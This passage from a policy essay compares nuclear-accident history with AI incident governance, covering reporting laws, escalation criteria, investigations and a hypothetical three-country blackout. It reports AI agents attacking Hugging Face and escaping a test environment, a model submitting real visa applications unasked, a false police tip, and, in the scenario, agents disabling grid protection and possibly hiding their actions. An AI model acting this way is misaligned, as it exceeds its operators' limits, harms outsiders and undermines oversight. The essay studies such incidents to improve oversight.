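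Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their draft AI agreement does not exist, but they want the text to be ready if it appears. The best precedent is the partial test ban of 1963, which had been drafted a year earlier. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 is a less hopeful precedent, and the AI draft makes similarly heavy demands. The draft would end the American lead in AI, and its limit on training computation is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ calculations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

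In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that even failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan can widen the range of ideas that governments are willing to discuss. Widening that range may be the draft's main use for now. The draft's appendix also describes a version that countries could adopt in stages, which could be more valuable, since James Goodby's smaller treaty succeeded when the full test ban could not.

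Congress already has plenty of bills. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on one that would let the government shut down risky models. Advocates could probably achieve more by testing existing bills on the people who would have to vote for or enforce them than by writing another. Kingdon called this kind of testing softening.

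### Reporting incidents and near misses

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was the kind of warning that a good reporting system passes on to other operators. The reporting requirements in current AI laws mostly would not cover an equivalent warning about an AI system.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. To tell whether it had to report an incident, a company would need to know much of what an investigation is supposed to discover. California officials said that the Hugging Face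 attack fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI.

European law did better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack to European regulators but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

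American federal agencies began to fill the gap in October 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that a model asked to complete a practice form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Three agencies then published voluntary guidance, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It covers near misses separately.

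The October definitions may matter most as text for a later law, like the IAEA's guidelines before Chernobyl. In May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, supported timely notification in principle. Six months later, Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

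Companies have a reason to be cautious about writing candid incident reports, because a record of what failed and when engineers knew about it is also useful to anyone suing them. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Liability should make companies more careful, but it may also discourage them from writing things down. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and honest reports. WANO's confidential reviews are another model, though the public learns little from them.

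### When should other governments be told?

The 1986 Notification Convention lets the government of the country where an accident happens judge whether it could matter to other countries. An AI agreement could give governments the same discretion or set a stricter rule.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident. A few kinds of event, including a developer's loss of control over a model, then go straight to the highest level even if nobody has been hurt. For the rest, the assessor groups incidents that share a cause, rates the harm, and checks whether it could cross borders or become irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

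The team applied the criteria to ten cases. Five qualified for an international response, including a spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude. Two warranted only an alert, one of them a security hole that exposed 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents. The team excluded the other three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

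Harm that builds up was the hardest to handle. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour. Together these amounted to a severe incident, though no single image would have counted as one. Gomez and colleagues found that California's law and the EU AI Act would tend to miss such cases because they cover incidents one at a time. The laws also usually apply only once harm is confirmed, and some of their terms are too vague for a developer to measure. Other fields have clearer rules: countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, and European financial firms use measurable limits such as 100,000 affected clients.

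The results are encouraging but not strong evidence, since the same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and scored them. The most useful part seems to be a short list of events that companies must always report, because it makes failing to report hardest to excuse.

### Investigators and friendly officials

The NRC began its reforms before the Kemeny commission reported, and Congress passed the Patriot Act before any inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Investigators who want to influence policy therefore need to publish something within weeks. METR published about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it could do so only because the company invited it in.

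GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and to specify which records developers must keep. Investigators could also agree on their main questions in advance. Arnold and Llerena suggest several, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, and how long the company took to notice.

Contacts in government may matter as much as any document. Bidgood's research suggests that advocates should look for officials who already agree with them instead of expecting a crisis to convert the others. Hawley, a Republican, and Murphy, a Democrat, are examples. So are Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, who are behind the bill on security standards for AI agents that Sabin reported on. Access alone is not enough, since Niels Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt and persuaded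 neither. Officials leave office, so advocates need contacts in both parties and among permanent staff.

### Measures of different sizes

After Three Mile Island, the moratorium failed but smaller measures went ahead, so it helps to have both large and small proposals ready. The table shows one way to match measures to events.

| Event | Measure to have ready | Nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks its limits inside the developer's own systems | Mandatory near-miss report | Davis-Besse, 1977: the warning did not reach other operators |
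| Agents damage another organisation | Independent investigation, security standards, liability | Three Mile Island: new rules and INPO |
| An AI system causes harm in several countries | Agreement on warning and assistance | Chernobyl: two treaties |
| Strong evidence that developers cannot control their most capable models | Internationally verified limits on training | The plans of 1946: no agreement |

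A small measure can make a larger one harder to win, as the partial test ban probably did. A modest AI law could reduce this risk by setting a date for legislators to reconsider stronger rules.

### Where AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents

Engineers could examine the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, but the causes of an AI incident are harder to establish because developers cannot read a model's reasons from the billions of numbers inside it. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI companies with NASA, which traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to a probable wiring fault and redesigned the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. The contrast is slightly overstated, since METR learned a good deal from the Hugging Face agents' transcripts, though it could say only what their motives seemed to be.

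Private companies also hold most of the evidence about AI incidents. Other countries could measure nuclear fallout, but outsiders have no independent way to examine an AI company's internal records. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that incidents confined to a company's own systems can stay hidden. Even the companies can be slow to notice incidents. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic did not find out until late September.

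Anyone can download and run open models, so there may be no company monitoring their use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which open models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Reporting duties that apply only to the leading developers would not cover such an attack.

Draft rules for AI also go out of date quickly, whereas the IAEA's guidelines were still usable after one or two years. Better training methods steadily increase what a developer can achieve with 10²⁴ calculations, so somebody would have to keep revising the limits in the draft treaty.

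Finally, AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so it does not meet the first of The Option Space's five conditions for an international agreement, which is an established institution. As a partial substitute, Arnold and Llerena mention that the EU AI Act allows European regulators to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

### A blackout in three countries

Suppose AI agents manage software updates for the electricity networks of Spain, Portugal and Morocco. A European company built the agents on an American developer's model. The agents are told to reduce the number of alarms, so they switch off a protection system. A minor fault then cuts the power in all three countries for nine hours, and several people die when their medical equipment stops.

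On the first day, nobody knows the cause. Ministers suspect foreign hackers, and some people online blame rogue AI without evidence. The incident might fail the first question in the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested, because nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. It would help if the law already required both companies to preserve their records after any major outage, and if the governments had a warning form on which they could write "cause unknown". The advocates' spokespeople should say what evidence would establish the cause and ask the companies to keep it, a request they can justify whatever the cause turns out to be.

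In the first month, the details of the law start to matter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting a serious incident: two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The company could argue that the two-day deadline did not apply because engineers had reversed the disruption by restoring power. Because Morocco is outside the European Union, it would depend on somebody choosing to inform it.

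By the third week, the records show what the agents did. Investigators with prior agreements giving them access to both companies could publish a first account by the end of the month. Otherwise, the public would have to rely on the developer's account, which would probably blame the European company's instructions and might be right. Advocates could now propose a rule barring agents from disabling protection systems without human approval. They could also propose a short agreement on warning other countries, adapted from the 1986 text. The draft treaty on superintelligence would fit this event badly, because the immediate problem was an existing model with too much authority.

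After a year, most people have stopped thinking about the blackout, and electricity companies are complaining about the cost of the new rule. The final investigation report may bring attention back for a week or two, so advocates should know its publication date and have a revised bill ready. The report's findings should also affect what advocates ask for. Evidence that the agents hid their actions from the operators would strengthen the case for limits on advanced models generally, whereas evidence that they simply followed a badly chosen target would mostly support better rules in the power industry.

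### How preparation could go wrong

Other groups also prepare for incidents, as the hydrogen bomb's supporters did. If a foreign government's AI caused a blackout, or if the incident showed how useful AI agents could be in war, military planners might benefit most. Companies would also argue that the answer to dangerous AI is more capable AI for defence. Advocates need a reply to that argument before the incident, including which defensive uses they would support.

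A shock can also produce a response with little connection to its cause. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, citing the American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq and used the September 2001 attacks to do it, although that government was largely unrelated to the attackers. But officials also justified the invasion with false claims about Iraqi weapons, so it is a poor model for anyone who cares about getting the policy right. A shock can also fail to produce a response to its possible cause. The possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory did not lead to worldwide limits on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

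Overclaiming is a more common risk, as the dispute over Carl Sagan's first nuclear winter figures showed. An advocate who blamed AI for the blackout on the first day and turned out to be wrong would be easier to ignore next time. Saying nothing until every fact is certain is also risky, because other people will have explained the event by then.

Advocates can plan for an accident without wanting one, as hospitals do, though some dislike discussing it because it can sound like hoping for people to get hurt. An advocate who expects to gain from a disaster may, however, exaggerate a small incident or be slow to help fix a flaw. One safeguard is to report dangers promptly, even if that prevents the event that would have drawn attention to them. Another is to propose only measures that would be worth adopting without a disaster. Advocates can then also use opportunities that arise without a disaster,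 as disarmament groups did with the 1992 halt to American nuclear tests.
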